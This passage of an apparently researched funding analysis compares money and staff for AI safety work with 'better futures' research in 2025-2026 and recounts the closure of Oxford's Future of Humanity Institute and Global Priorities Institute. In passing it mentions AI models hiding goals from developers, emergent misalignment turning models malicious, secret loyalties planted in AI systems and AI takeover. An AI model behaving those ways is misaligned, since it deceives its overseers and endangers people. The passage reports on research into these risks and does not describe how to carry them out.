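| Total | $604M to $662M | $1.7B to $2.0B |

These figures mostly use the funders' own labels, so they are close to a narrow count. Moving projects to better futures under a topic count would change this large total little, but could greatly increase the total for better futures.

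The total also leaves out nuclear and biosecurity spending by governments and many other foundations. Including public money for arms control and disease surveillance would make work on survival look far better funded, but that money would have to be discounted as steeply as public spending on schools and courts.

### AI companies, governments and donated computing

A table of grants leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. The 2025 headcount lists 40 safety and governance staff at Google DeepMind, 40 at Anthropic, 25 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, for a total of 110. These are an outsider's estimates and may be low. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the headcount lists 30 on the technical side.

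Coefficient's chief executive writes that some of the people he tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company. If each of the 110 company researchers costs $1 million to $3 million a year in pay and computing, the companies spend $110 million to $330 million a year. This is only an illustration, and the range could easily be too narrow.

It's also unclear how much of the work should count as reducing extinction risk. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions reduces a danger, but it also helps make a product that businesses will buy, so the company would do some of this work even if nobody there worried about extinction. Research on whether a model is hiding its goals from its developers more clearly counts, though it may also have commercial uses.

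Governments have built up safety institutes since 2023. The same headcount lists 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Assuming $300,000 per person, again for illustration, those 135 people would cost about $40 million a year. Including the companies, total spending on survival in 2025 would come to roughly $750 million to $1 billion.

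Public programmes also fund outside researchers. The UK institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, with contributions from the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and others. The partners don't publish how much each gave, so adding the full amount would count some philanthropic money twice. In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for work on AI interpretability, control and robustness.

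In October 2026, Nvidia promised computing for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The company values it at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year if it spreads the gift evenly. That isn't equivalent to $50 million in cash, because computing time can't pay salaries and the valuation is Nvidia's own.

Including companies and governments in the count would probably widen the gap with better futures research, since they have more obvious reasons to prevent accidents and attacks than to study questions such as who should own distant galaxies. They matter less to a donor's decision, though, because a donor can't hire Anthropic's researchers or redirect the European AI Office's budget.

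### How many people work on AI safety

The staff in Manifund's table are grantmakers and the people who support them. Coefficient's 75, for example, include 43 people on its AI-focused teams and a share of its operations and communications staff. Grantmaking staff do little of the research themselves, so a headcount of the field has to come from another source.

The newest estimate dates from September 2025. Its author found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time equivalents at each worked on AI safety. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The totals were about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical, so the field almost tripled in three years.

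The list overcounts some organisations and undercounts others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it has about 18 technical staff, but the list gives 10. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed people do relevant work. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. The list also omits many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on AI safety but don't belong to an organisation that uses the term. The undercounting is probably larger than the overcounting, so 1,100 is better read as the number of people at known AI safety organisations than as the size of the whole field.

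A few of the 1,100 people in the AI safety total should be counted under better futures instead. They include eight people at Forethought and five at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which both do better-futures work even on a narrow count. A topic count would also move three people at the Meaning Alignment Institute, three at Compassion in Machine Learning and two at Formation Research, which studies lock-in. Moving all 21 would shrink the AI safety total by less than 2%, but they may be a large part of the better-futures field, so leaving them under AI safety would distort the ratio.

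There doesn't seem to be a comparable count for 2026. If the technical research workforce kept growing at its long-run rate of 21% a year, it would have about 750 people by late 2026. The true number could be much higher. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. If only a fifth of them found jobs in the field, it would gain at least 400 people.

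Even so, funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient's AI commitments roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025 and are on course to triple in 2026, while training a senior researcher takes years. The gap between AI safety and better futures may therefore be wider in dollars than in people. MacAskill and Trammell's estimate combines money and labour in one range, but the ratio relevant to a donor may be quite different from the one relevant to a researcher.

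### Small beside AI development, large beside better futures

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). That is about $2 billion a day, roughly what philanthropists will commit to survival work in the whole year.

The comparison is rough because the figure includes some new data centres that will run ordinary cloud services, and leaves out AI developers' salaries and all of other companies' spending. But no plausible correction would bring the two numbers close together.

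Staff numbers show a similar pattern. OpenAI had about 3,000 employees by 2025, nearly three times the 1,100 people counted in AI safety worldwide. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development between January 2010 and February 2026. Job postings don't measure headcount, and a company may advertise the same job more than once, but 1.6 million is still vastly more than 1,100.

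People in AI safety often cite comparisons like these to show that their field is neglected. They are right in the sense that good projects still go without money or staff, even if the field's budget has just tripled. Coefficient's chief executive wrote in March 2026 that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across its focus areas, and Coefficient said in September that AI safety and biosecurity had more promising projects than people to work on them.

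Spending on AI development doesn't by itself make AI safety neglected, however, because building a data centre doesn't reduce a safety researcher's budget. Such spending may make the problem more urgent, by bringing dangerous systems closer, and harder to solve, because companies can outbid nonprofits for researchers.

The same $725 billion in spending also makes research on better futures more urgent. If very capable AI arrives within a few years, people will have less time to prevent AI takeovers. They will also have less time to decide how to treat digital minds and to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. The spending is therefore a reason to put more resources into both fields, and doesn't favour one over the other.

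If better-futures work got $30 million in 2026, it would have about one-sixtieth of the funding for survival work, and both would be tiny next to the AI industry. Neglect would be a good reason to favor AI safety over a new wing for an art museum, but it would also favor better futures over AI safety, however much the AI companies spend.

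## Counting the money and people in better-futures work

Better-futures work will receive roughly $13 million to $42 million in 2026 if we count by topic, and between 44 and 123 people do it. Survival work will receive 40 to 150 times as much money and employs 9 to 34 times as many people. These ranges are wide because Forethought's budget is the only firm figure on the better-futures side. We estimated the rest from staff numbers, a few known grants and assumptions, and readers who know a group better can substitute their own figures.

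### Forethought

Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI, is probably the largest group in the field. It has grown quickly, from eight people in the September 2025 headcount to 14 on its *About us* page in November 2026, but it is still small. Nine of the 14 were in research roles. The Centre for the Governance of AI, one of many AI governance groups, expanded its research team from 11 to 17 during 2025 (GovAI 2026).

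The 14 don't include affiliates or visiting fellows. Fin Moorhouse, for instance, was a research fellow at Forethought in April 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fin Moorhouse*, but he was not among the 14 in November.

Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) proposed a 2026 budget of either $4.1 million for about 13 full-time equivalents or $5.1 million for about 16. Both come to just under $320,000 per person, a rough estimate of the cost per researcher at similar groups. Forethought already had enough money to cover the smaller budget until mid-December 2026, and it asked for $3.9 million to fund the larger one until June 2027.

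Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition* reports that the group raised $5.2 million from private donors and institutions in the year before its appeal on Manifund in late 2025. When Forethought launched, a commenter asked it to name the two wealthy donors behind it, so much of the early money may have come from very few people. Forethought is the largest better-futures group, and both Longview and Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of survival work, recommend it to donors in their networks. But Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's grants, doesn't fund Forethought because it decided the group was not a good fit for its preferences. Forethought's director said he couldn't speak to the foundation's reasons.

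Forethought expected to work on five research topics in 2026:

- AI character, meaning the values and habits that companies should give their systems.
- AI-enabled coups, including how to detect "secret loyalties" that somebody has hidden in an AI system.
- Follow-up questions from the Better Futures essays, such as whether liberal democracy is enough to reach a near-best future.
- Deals with AIs, where people offer a misaligned system something it wants so that it has less reason to take over.
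- Space governance.

A narrow count puts all of Forethought's money on the better-futures side. Counting by topic would move its work on deals with AIs to the survival side, because those deals are meant to reduce the risk of a takeover. If each topic takes a fifth of the budget and staff, that leaves $3.3 million to $4.1 million and 11 of the 14 staff on the better-futures side.

Even that may be an overestimate. Forethought's *Donate* page lists five highlights from the more than 20 papers of its first year, and only the Better Futures series (August 2025) is mainly about reaching a near-best future. Two of the others concern how fast AI progress might accelerate, one concerns coups, and one concerns AI tools that reduce existential risk. The 2026 papers listed on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page are also mixed. They include *The importance of AI character* (March) and *Moral public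 goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (February), but also a series about an international project to build AGI (January), which most funders would call AI governance.

### Suffering risks and cooperation between AIs

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London charity, tries to reduce s-risks, mainly by studying how powerful AI systems could avoid conflict with each other. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes two main research agendas. One is on "personas", the characters a language model can take on, including malicious ones. The other is on safe Pareto improvements, changes to the way AIs bargain that leave every party at least as well off as they would otherwise be. CLR wants to persuade AI companies to build these improvements into their systems, and it published a research agenda on the subject in April 2026.

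CLR's best-known recent work is about personas. It collaborated on the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can turn malicious in general. It then led work on inoculation prompting, a simple technique that can prevent this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done follow-up research. This is a success for such a small group, but it makes CLR hard to classify, because a study of why language models turn malicious would fit in an AI safety portfolio, whatever the researchers think about s-risks. A count by topic should therefore include perhaps half of CLR's work.

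The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had five staff in the 2025 headcount. Its executive director had stepped down in January of that year, and Mia Taylor, one of the two people who replaced him, left in August and later joined Forethought. Moves like hers don't make the field bigger. For 2026, CLR sought $400,000 and planned to hire three to five people, so it may now have five to ten. At Forethought's cost per person, that many people would cost $1.6 million to $3.2 million. CLR's *Transparency* (2026) links to its annual budgets, which donors can use to check this estimate, and lists Macroscopic, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Community Foundation Ireland as its main institutional funders.

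The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation between AI systems. Manifund reports that in 2026 it joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's charity and the British research agency ARIA in a call for proposals on how multiple AIs interact. The call closed in August and offered up to $10 million across all the funders, with awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. But the call was titled "multi-agent safety", and much of this research aims to prevent accidents. The foundation also helped pay for CLR's research on what makes a model spiteful, so adding the two groups' budgets together would count some money twice.

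### Digital minds

Several groups study whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and what people would owe them if so. This is the clearest example of better-futures research, because it hardly affects whether humanity survives.

Eleos AI Research works almost entirely on AI welfare. Some of its staff mentor fellows at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Dillon Plunkett, its chief scientist, runs experiments to test, for example, when the preferences a model reports differ from those its choices reveal (MATS, *Dillon Plunkett*). Patrick Butlin takes a more philosophical approach, asking what it would take for the "assistant" character in a chatbot to be a moral patient, a being whose interests count (MATS, *Patrick Butlin*). Eleos also organises events to build the field, and Rosie Campbell proposes a workshop for legal experts (MATS, *Rosie Campbell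 (Eleos)*). Eleos's 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview is representative of its output.

It seems reasonable to assume that Eleos has 5 to 12 staff, who would cost $1.6 million to $3.8 million at $320,000 each. That per-person figure is plausible, since Eleos AI Research's *Research Scientist* job posting lists a salary of $201,634 to $428,982, depending on seniority.

Rethink Priorities, a research group that covers many causes, is much larger, but only a small part of it is relevant. At the end of 2025, it had a core budget of $7.5 million for 2026 and said it could use at least $9.3 million, partly for "upcoming AI cognition and digital minds work". If digital minds take 5% to 20% of the core budget, that adds $0.4 million to $1.5 million and one to five people.

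New York University and Sentience Institute also work on the subject. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* recounts that *The Guardian* sought views on AI consciousness in 2026 from Jeff Sebo, who leads the work at the university, and Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the institute. Sebo thinks current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious but that the idea will become more plausible over time, while Anthis stressed how differently brains and AI systems came about. Their comments don't include budget or staff figures, so the totals below include an assumed 3 to 10 people and $1.0 million to $3.2 million for the two groups together.

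AI companies work on digital minds too. Anthropic's interpretability team has published research on "functional emotions" in one of its models, and the company planned to have some of its safety fellows work on model welfare. The totals exclude this work, just as the main survival total excludes the companies' own safety teams.

*Digital minds in 2025* reports that the Astera Institute plans to spend over $600 million in a decade on neuroscience, studying how the brain produces conscious experience, cognition and intelligent behaviour. Spread evenly, that would be over $60 million a year, more than everything else in this count combined. It seems better to leave Astera out. You could argue for including a tenth of the money, because a theory of consciousness might tell us which AI systems are conscious. But then you should also include a share of the budget of every other laboratory that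 studies consciousness, and most of those scientists have never considered the rights of digital minds.

### Power, public reasoning and space

Groups that study AI-enabled coups, gradual disempowerment, public reasoning and space governance are harder to count, because much of the work happens inside organisations with other aims.

Some of these groups are tiny. The Meaning Alignment Institute, Compassion in Machine Learning and Formation Research had eight people in total in the 2025 headcount. The six small groups that fit a strict definition of the topic received a total of $673,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants, but they presumably have other income. A fair estimate for all such small groups seems to be $1 million to $3 million and 8 to 15 people.

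The Future of Life Foundation is relevant because of its fellowship programme. Forethought says the call for applicants drew on its paper on AI tools for existential security, which argues for AI that improves people's reasoning and coordination. The topic count includes the Future of Life Foundation and the Cooperative AI Foundation at a combined $2 million to $10 million and 5 to 20 people. These ranges are another allowance, and they're wide because both groups may fund outside researchers as well as paying staff.

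AI safety funders are also starting to support work on power concentration. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026 to the GTR AI Safety Fund, whose priorities include power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. The money will last three to seven years, so the fund will spend €7 million to €17 million a year, but that also has to cover cybersecurity, loss of control and several other priorities.

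Space governance seems to be at an even earlier stage. Forethought planned to work with the philosopher Toby Ord and outside experts in 2026 to find out what strategy and policy work would be useful. In its later *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, Forethought said it was actively working on the subject. The totals include an allowance of $1 million to $5 million and 3 to 15 people for specialist groups on space governance, gradual disempowerment and power concentration.

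### Macroscopic and Longview

The largest uncertainty is how much two private funders give to better futures. Macroscopic, called the Center for Emerging Risk Research or Polaris Ventures in older documents, gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. If most of this went to AI welfare and cooperation, better futures would be far better funded than anyone claims.

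That is unlikely, because Macroscopic's money also has to cover AI misuse, animal welfare, and reason and democracy. Manifund found that AI governance was the only AI programme named on Macroscopic's staff page. Macroscopic also worked with the Astralis Foundation on a call for proposals worth about $10 million, described in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026). The call is about how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe, so nearly all of it counts as AI governance.

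Longview has a private fund for digital minds, which it has called both the Digital Minds Fund and the Digital Sentience Fund. On 1 November 2026, the fund had no working web page, and the link to it on Longview's AI page was broken. The fund may still be open, since Longview's private funds are for donors who give over $100,000 and hardly need public pages. In 2025, Longview directed $60 million to AI and about $15 million to everything else, including work on nuclear weapons. Unless Longview counts digital minds under AI, the fund probably gave well under $15 million that year.

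Good Ventures may become a third source of funding. It had turned down Forethought, but by the end of 2025 it seemed open to supporting digital minds work that Coefficient recommends, according to *Digital minds in 2025*.

Macroscopic funds part of CLR, so adding its grants to its grantees' budgets would count some money twice. We instead include $2 million to $10 million for grants from Macroscopic and Longview to people and groups not counted elsewhere, such as university philosophers, and assume that these grants support 5 to 30 people.

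### "Only like twelve people"

In an EA Forum post, a Forethought employee argued that failing to reach a near-best future accounts for most of the value we stand to lose, and that "only like twelve people" are working on the problem. The post later gives the number as "around ten". The tone is jokey, but the claim is easy to remember and people will probably repeat it, so it is worth checking against the staff lists.

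The claim is roughly true if we count only people whose main job is to research how humanity could reach a near-best future in the very long run. This leaves out everyone who works on s-risks, coups or present-day AI systems, as well as managers and operations staff. Of Forethought's five topics, space governance and the follow-up to Better Futures clearly fit, and AI character arguably does. If its nine researchers divide their time evenly among the five, that's about four or five full-time people. Ord, Moorhouse and a handful of academics could bring the number to ten or twelve.

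Counting all nine Forethought researchers and two or three at Eleos also gives about twelve people. But that is a different list, and it includes people who work mainly on military coups or a chatbot's self-reports.

The post compares twelve people with the scale of Flourishing as a whole, which is most of the value that humanity could lose. Its count is too narrow for that comparison. MacAskill's *Better Futures* includes AI rights, value alignment, collective decision-making and preventing autocracy among the ways to improve the future. People who work on those are working on part of the same problem, so they belong in the count. The post itself says that other work, such as campaigning for justice, often makes a near-best future more likely, but it counts only people who aim specifically at such a future.

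The field has 27 to 46 people on a narrow count and 44 to 123 on a topic count. The post suggests that at least 100 people should be looking into the problem. The topic count reaches 100 only near its upper end, and most of the people it includes would not describe their jobs as better-futures work.

### The totals

The table gives estimates for 2026. Where a group's budget is unknown, the estimate is based on $320,000 per person, which probably overstates what universities and very small nonprofits pay.

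| Group | Narrow count | Topic count |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $4.1M to $5.1M, 14 people | $3.3M to $4.1M, 11 people |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1.6M to $3.2M, 5 to 10 people | $0.8M to $1.6M, 3 to 5 people |
| Eleos AI Research | $1.6M to $3.8M, 5 to 12 people | the same |
| New York University and Sentience Institute (allowance) | $1.0M to $3.2M, 3 to 10 people | the same |
| Rethink Priorities, digital minds only | none | $0.4M to $1.5M, 1 to 5 people |
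| Small groups on AI values, democracy and lock-in | none | $1M to $3M, 8 to 15 people |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and Future of Life Foundation (allowance) | none | $2M to $10M, 5 to 20 people |
| Specialists in disempowerment, power and space (allowance) | none | $1M to $5M, 3 to 15 people |
| Other grants from Macroscopic and Longview (allowance) | none | $2M to $10M, 5 to 30 people |
| Total | $8.3M to $15.3M, 27 to 46 people | $13.1M to $42.2M, 44 to 123 people |

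The last three allowances make up about 60% of the upper topic total, so the upper end of the range is much less certain than the lower end. FAR.AI, an AI safety group, received over $30 million in commitments in 2025, about twice the upper narrow total for the whole better-futures field.

The wide count also includes part of AI governance, which requires two more assumptions. The first is that governance receives between 17% and 45% of survival money. The low figure is the share of policy grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 pool, and the high figure is governance's share of the 2025 headcount. The second assumption is that between 10% and 50% of governance's effect is on Flourishing. Under these assumptions, $29 million to $450 million of the 2026 money for survival work counts toward Flourishing instead, along with 50 to 250 people.

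### The ratios

We now divide the survival totals by these figures. Survival work received $604 million to $662 million in 2025 and will receive about $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion in 2026. Between 1,100 and 1,500 people work in the field. The lower figure is the count from September 2025, and the higher one assumes that 400 fellowship graduates have since found jobs in the field.

| Sorting rule | Money in 2025 | Money in 2026 | People |
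|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 40 to 80 times | 110 to 240 times | 24 to 56 times |
| Topic | 14 to 50 times | 40 to 150 times | 9 to 34 times |
| Wide | 3 to 27 times | 3 to 42 times | 2 to 15 times |

The 2025 column is based on the assumption that better-futures groups had the same income in 2025 as in 2026. That is about right for Forethought, which raised $5.2 million in 2025. If the other groups had less income in 2025 than in 2026, the true ratios for 2025 were higher.

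MacAskill and Trammell published their range of 10 to 100 times in August 2025, and both the narrow and the topic count of money for that year fall inside it. In 2026 the narrow count is above the range and the topic count extends past its upper end, entirely because money for survival work has roughly tripled. The range may now be out of date, and for money it is probably too low.

The topic ratio for people lies in the lower part of the range, and the gap is small only with a wide count. The ratios for money and people differ so much because survival funders are committing over $1 million for each person in the headcount, more than three times what Forethought spends per person. Part of that money pays for computing, part is for later years, and some will pay for people who aren't in the headcount or haven't been hired yet. If half of Coefficient's $1 billion is for work after 2026, the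 topic ratio for money falls to between 28 and 115.

The result is most sensitive to Macroscopic's funding. If Macroscopic gave the full $100 million in 2026 and a third of that went to AI welfare and cooperation, the upper topic total would rise to about $75 million, and the lowest topic ratio for money would fall from 40 to about 23, which is still a large gap. The topic ratio would fall below 10 only if the table were missing well over $100 million of better-futures funding, which is hard to believe in a field where the largest group spends $5 million.

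Only the wide count can close most of the gap, and that result depends on its assumptions. Its lowest ratios require governance to receive 45% of all survival money and to do half its good by improving the future. The count also leaves out any contribution better-futures work makes to human survival, and including it would push the wide ratios back up.

### Why nobody has adjusted for quality

MacAskill and Trammell's estimate is of quality-adjusted resources, so these raw ratios aren't a direct test of it. A quality adjustment would discount badly aimed work and count an excellent senior researcher for more than a beginner.

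Adjusting for how well the money is aimed could easily change the result by a factor of two in either direction. Suppose half of better-futures money is well aimed but only a quarter of survival money is, because a lot of it goes to research programmes that already have plenty of people. The topic ratio for 2026 would drop from between 40 and 150 to between 20 and 75. If the fractions are the other way round, because better-futures research is mostly exploratory and few people can act on it, the ratio rises to between 80 and 300. Both cases are plausible, and the fractions could differ by much more than a factor of two.

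Most of the available evidence about quality comes from endorsements. Forethought points out that its research influenced 80,000 Hours' ranking of problems and that it advises staff at leading AI companies. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who made a grant to Forethought through Manifund, said he had not engaged much with its work and was relying partly on the good opinion of people he respects. Ethan Perez, another AI safety researcher, wrote that Forethought had been one of the biggest influences on his research. This suggests that some of the benefit of a better-futures group goes to AI safety, and anyone adjusting for quality would have to decide where to count it.

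A critic on the same page, posting as Serhat, objected that publications, podcast views and influence within one community don't show that any risk has fallen. Serhat pointed to Forethought's paper on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, where estimates for a key parameter run from 0.8 to 2.4, on both sides of the threshold for an explosion. Serhat asked what independently verifiable outcome would show that the research was working. That's a fair question, and it applies to a good deal of AI safety research as well. Forethought's director has conceded that the group is a high-variance bet and that it is pretty unclear how to calculate its value even roughly.

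The quality of this work is hard to measure because its outcomes are so far away. We can't wait to see whether a paper on digital rights made the next million years better, just as we can't observe an AI takeover that a safety technique prevented. Salaries are a weak substitute. The top of Eleos's pay range is about twice the bottom, which suggests that it values one of its most senior scientists about as much as two junior ones. But pay mostly reflects what somebody could earn elsewhere, and an AI company will pay a great deal for skills that have nothing to do with the quality of the future.

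A more promising method would be to have the same evaluators score projects from both fields. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's panels already do something like this, but the sums they recommend depend partly on how much money a group already has and how much more it could use. In 2025, the Freedom panel recommended 260 times as much for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as for Forethought, but it didn't necessarily think the institute's work was 260 times as good.

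## Institutes and funds that closed or changed course

Two research institutes at Oxford closed, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) on 16 April 2024 and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the end of July 2025. Both worked on survival as well as better futures. In 2026, two longtermist funds also closed, and the British research agency ARIA merged an area called Collective Flourishing into a larger one.

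The 2026 totals for better-futures work exclude both institutes. Anyone using an older list would have to remove them and then check where their staff went, because several now work at groups already in the count.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. At first he had only three paid researchers. One of them, Sandberg, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that they sometimes had to study less relevant topics to pay the bills.

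That changed after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The donation behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors.

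FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them altogether. Counting grants in 2018 would therefore have greatly overstated the size the institute reached.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2020. FHI's largest team left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, and by June 2022 the institute was back to its 2017 headcount. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

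### Why FHI closed

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg gives the example of a small grant that took 308 emails to get into FHI's account, even though the funder and the university had both already approved it.

Ough describes a more serious case in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI researcher Jan Kulveit had led a forecasting project during the first wave of COVID-19, and philanthropists offered money to extend it worldwide. Accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers, so the extension never happened. All the former staff Ough interviewed believed that the hiring freeze and similar measures were an attempt to throttle their work.

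Ough also found plenty of evidence that FHI made things worse for itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and failed to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the bill.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, and Bostrom thinks it set the institute back by about a year. Sandberg concedes that FHI neglected university politics and handled its growth from an informal group into a larger organisation rather badly.

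Oxford has said only that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and that it decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. Oxford had suspended him in 2023 over a racist email he wrote in 1996, shortly after he published an apology for it. That August, it concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university also told him the email had nothing to do with the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

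Most of this testimony comes from people who worked at FHI, and the head of the faculty declined to comment. Still, the two explanations are compatible. FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, most of its researchers weren't philosophers, and its director spent little time keeping the faculty happy. A faculty with few administrators could find that intolerable without objecting to the research.

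Nobody involved claims that FHI ran out of money or that Oxford judged its research worthless. If paperwork caused the closure, FHI's topics lost support for a bad reason, and that kind of neglect makes a problem more promising to work on.

### How much of FHI's work was on better futures

FHI's closing statement lists 61 key papers, of which 36 come under existential risk, AI safety, AI governance or biological risk. Ten come under digital minds, longtermism or "grand futures", a programme on the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve. The rest cover subjects such as human enhancement and moral uncertainty. Safety and better futures research are hard to separate here too, since one of the AI governance papers is about how to distribute the benefits of AI.

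If the 40 staff had split in the same proportions, about 24 would have worked on survival and seven on better futures. This estimate is crude, because the papers span two decades and some predate the institute. But it shows how closing a mixed institute can widen the gap even when most of its staff work on survival.

Suppose an institute with this mix closed today and everyone there left research. The number of people working on survival might fall from 1,124 to 1,100, the figure in the 2025 headcount, and the number working on better futures from 51 to 44, the low end of the topic count. The ratio of survival to better-futures researchers would rise from 22 to 25, because better-futures work would lose about 14% of its people and survival work only about 2%.

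### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018 and employed philosophers, economists and psychologists. Its staff gave priority to projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce. The institute's *History of GPI* lists their publications, along with papers by affiliates and outsiders. Excluding those on animal welfare and effective giving, the list contains five books and 161 papers.

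| Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction and other catastrophes, including risks from AI | 40 | 25% |
| Other ethics of the long-term future, such as population ethics | 29 | 18% |
| Digital minds | 15 | 9% |
| Decision theory and moral uncertainty | 27 | 17% |
| Everything else, such as welfare economics and the use of evidence in policy | 50 | 31% |

The table mostly follows GPI's own headings. The main exception is 11 papers from the section on future generations, which are in the first row because their titles show they are about extinction or catastrophe.

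The first row overstates how much GPI did for survival, since some of those papers question whether preventing extinction deserves priority. Alexandrie and Eden, for example, argue that preventing extinction isn't uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. Pettigrew asks whether longtermists should recommend hastening extinction instead of delaying it.

A strict topic count of better-futures work would include the 15 papers on digital minds and three in political philosophy, on longtermist reform of institutions, economic inequality and the freedom of future people. Together they make up 11% of the total. Adding the 29 papers in the second row raises the share to 29%. Those 29 papers are hard to classify because population ethics helps us decide which futures are good, but a proof about how to rank populations does little to bring a good one about.

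All 15 papers on digital minds date from 2024 or later, or were still awaiting publication when GPI closed. Six staff members wrote them, some with outside co-authors. GPI had therefore become a centre for research on digital minds only about a year before it closed.

GPI announced its closure without giving a reason, and neither Oxford nor the institute's funders seem to have explained it publicly. Money was available at least for a while, since Open Philanthropy recommended two grants worth about £2.4 million for GPI's running costs, on top of earlier support in February 2023.

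GPI belonged to the same faculty that closed FHI. In November 2024, eight months before GPI closed, Ough cited it as a comparable institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as less zany and easier for academics to understand. The faculty may have lost patience with GPI, a grant may have run out, or too many of the staff may have left. There is no public evidence to decide between these explanations, so GPI's closure shouldn't count for or against the claim that better futures are neglected for bad reasons.

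### Where the researchers went

Much of FHI's work on survival continued elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI continued the governance research after it left FHI. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at FHI, later led alignment at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. By late 2024, Toby Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, and Stuart Armstrong had co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI.

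Better-futures researchers had fewer organizations to move to than AI safety researchers did. The closest thing to a successor is Forethought, which had 14 staff in November 2026. MacAskill had been on GPI's staff, Trammell was a GPI affiliate, and Fin Moorhouse had been a research scholar at FHI.

Part of the digital minds agenda moved to Eleos AI Research. Patrick Butlin, who works there, wrote for both Oxford institutes. FHI's list of key papers includes his 2023 paper on consciousness in AI, and GPI's list names him as a member of staff. He also wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) with others, including Robert Long, who had led FHI's digital minds programme.

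Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research and was finishing a book on grand futures. Bostrom resigned from Oxford after the closure, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. His book *Deep Utopia*, also from 2024, considers a world in which superintelligent AI has gone well. He told Ough that working out what good outcomes would look like had seemed less urgent when he wrote *Superintelligence*.

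In its closing statement, FHI took comfort that AI labs, government agencies and nonprofits now study topics it once pursued almost alone. This is much more true of AI safety than of digital minds, which only a few small groups study.

### What a university could offer

The most obvious benefit of a university post is peer review, or at least strong pressure to seek it. *The Philosophical Quarterly* published two papers by GPI philosopher Adam Bales, one about AI takeover and one arguing against creating AI systems that serve us willingly. Forethought published the Better Futures essays itself. Self-publishing is faster and lets people write about questions that journal editors would find strange, but no independent referee had to approve the arguments. Referees can often spot a bad inference, even when they can't check a forecast about the next million years.

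Universities also train people. FHI began funding doctoral students at Oxford in 2018, in fields from law to zoology. GPI ran a pre-doctoral programme for economists, and 14 of its alumni went on to places such as MIT, Stanford and the London School of Economics. Nonprofits can run fellowships, but they can't award the doctorates that philosophers usually need for an academic career.

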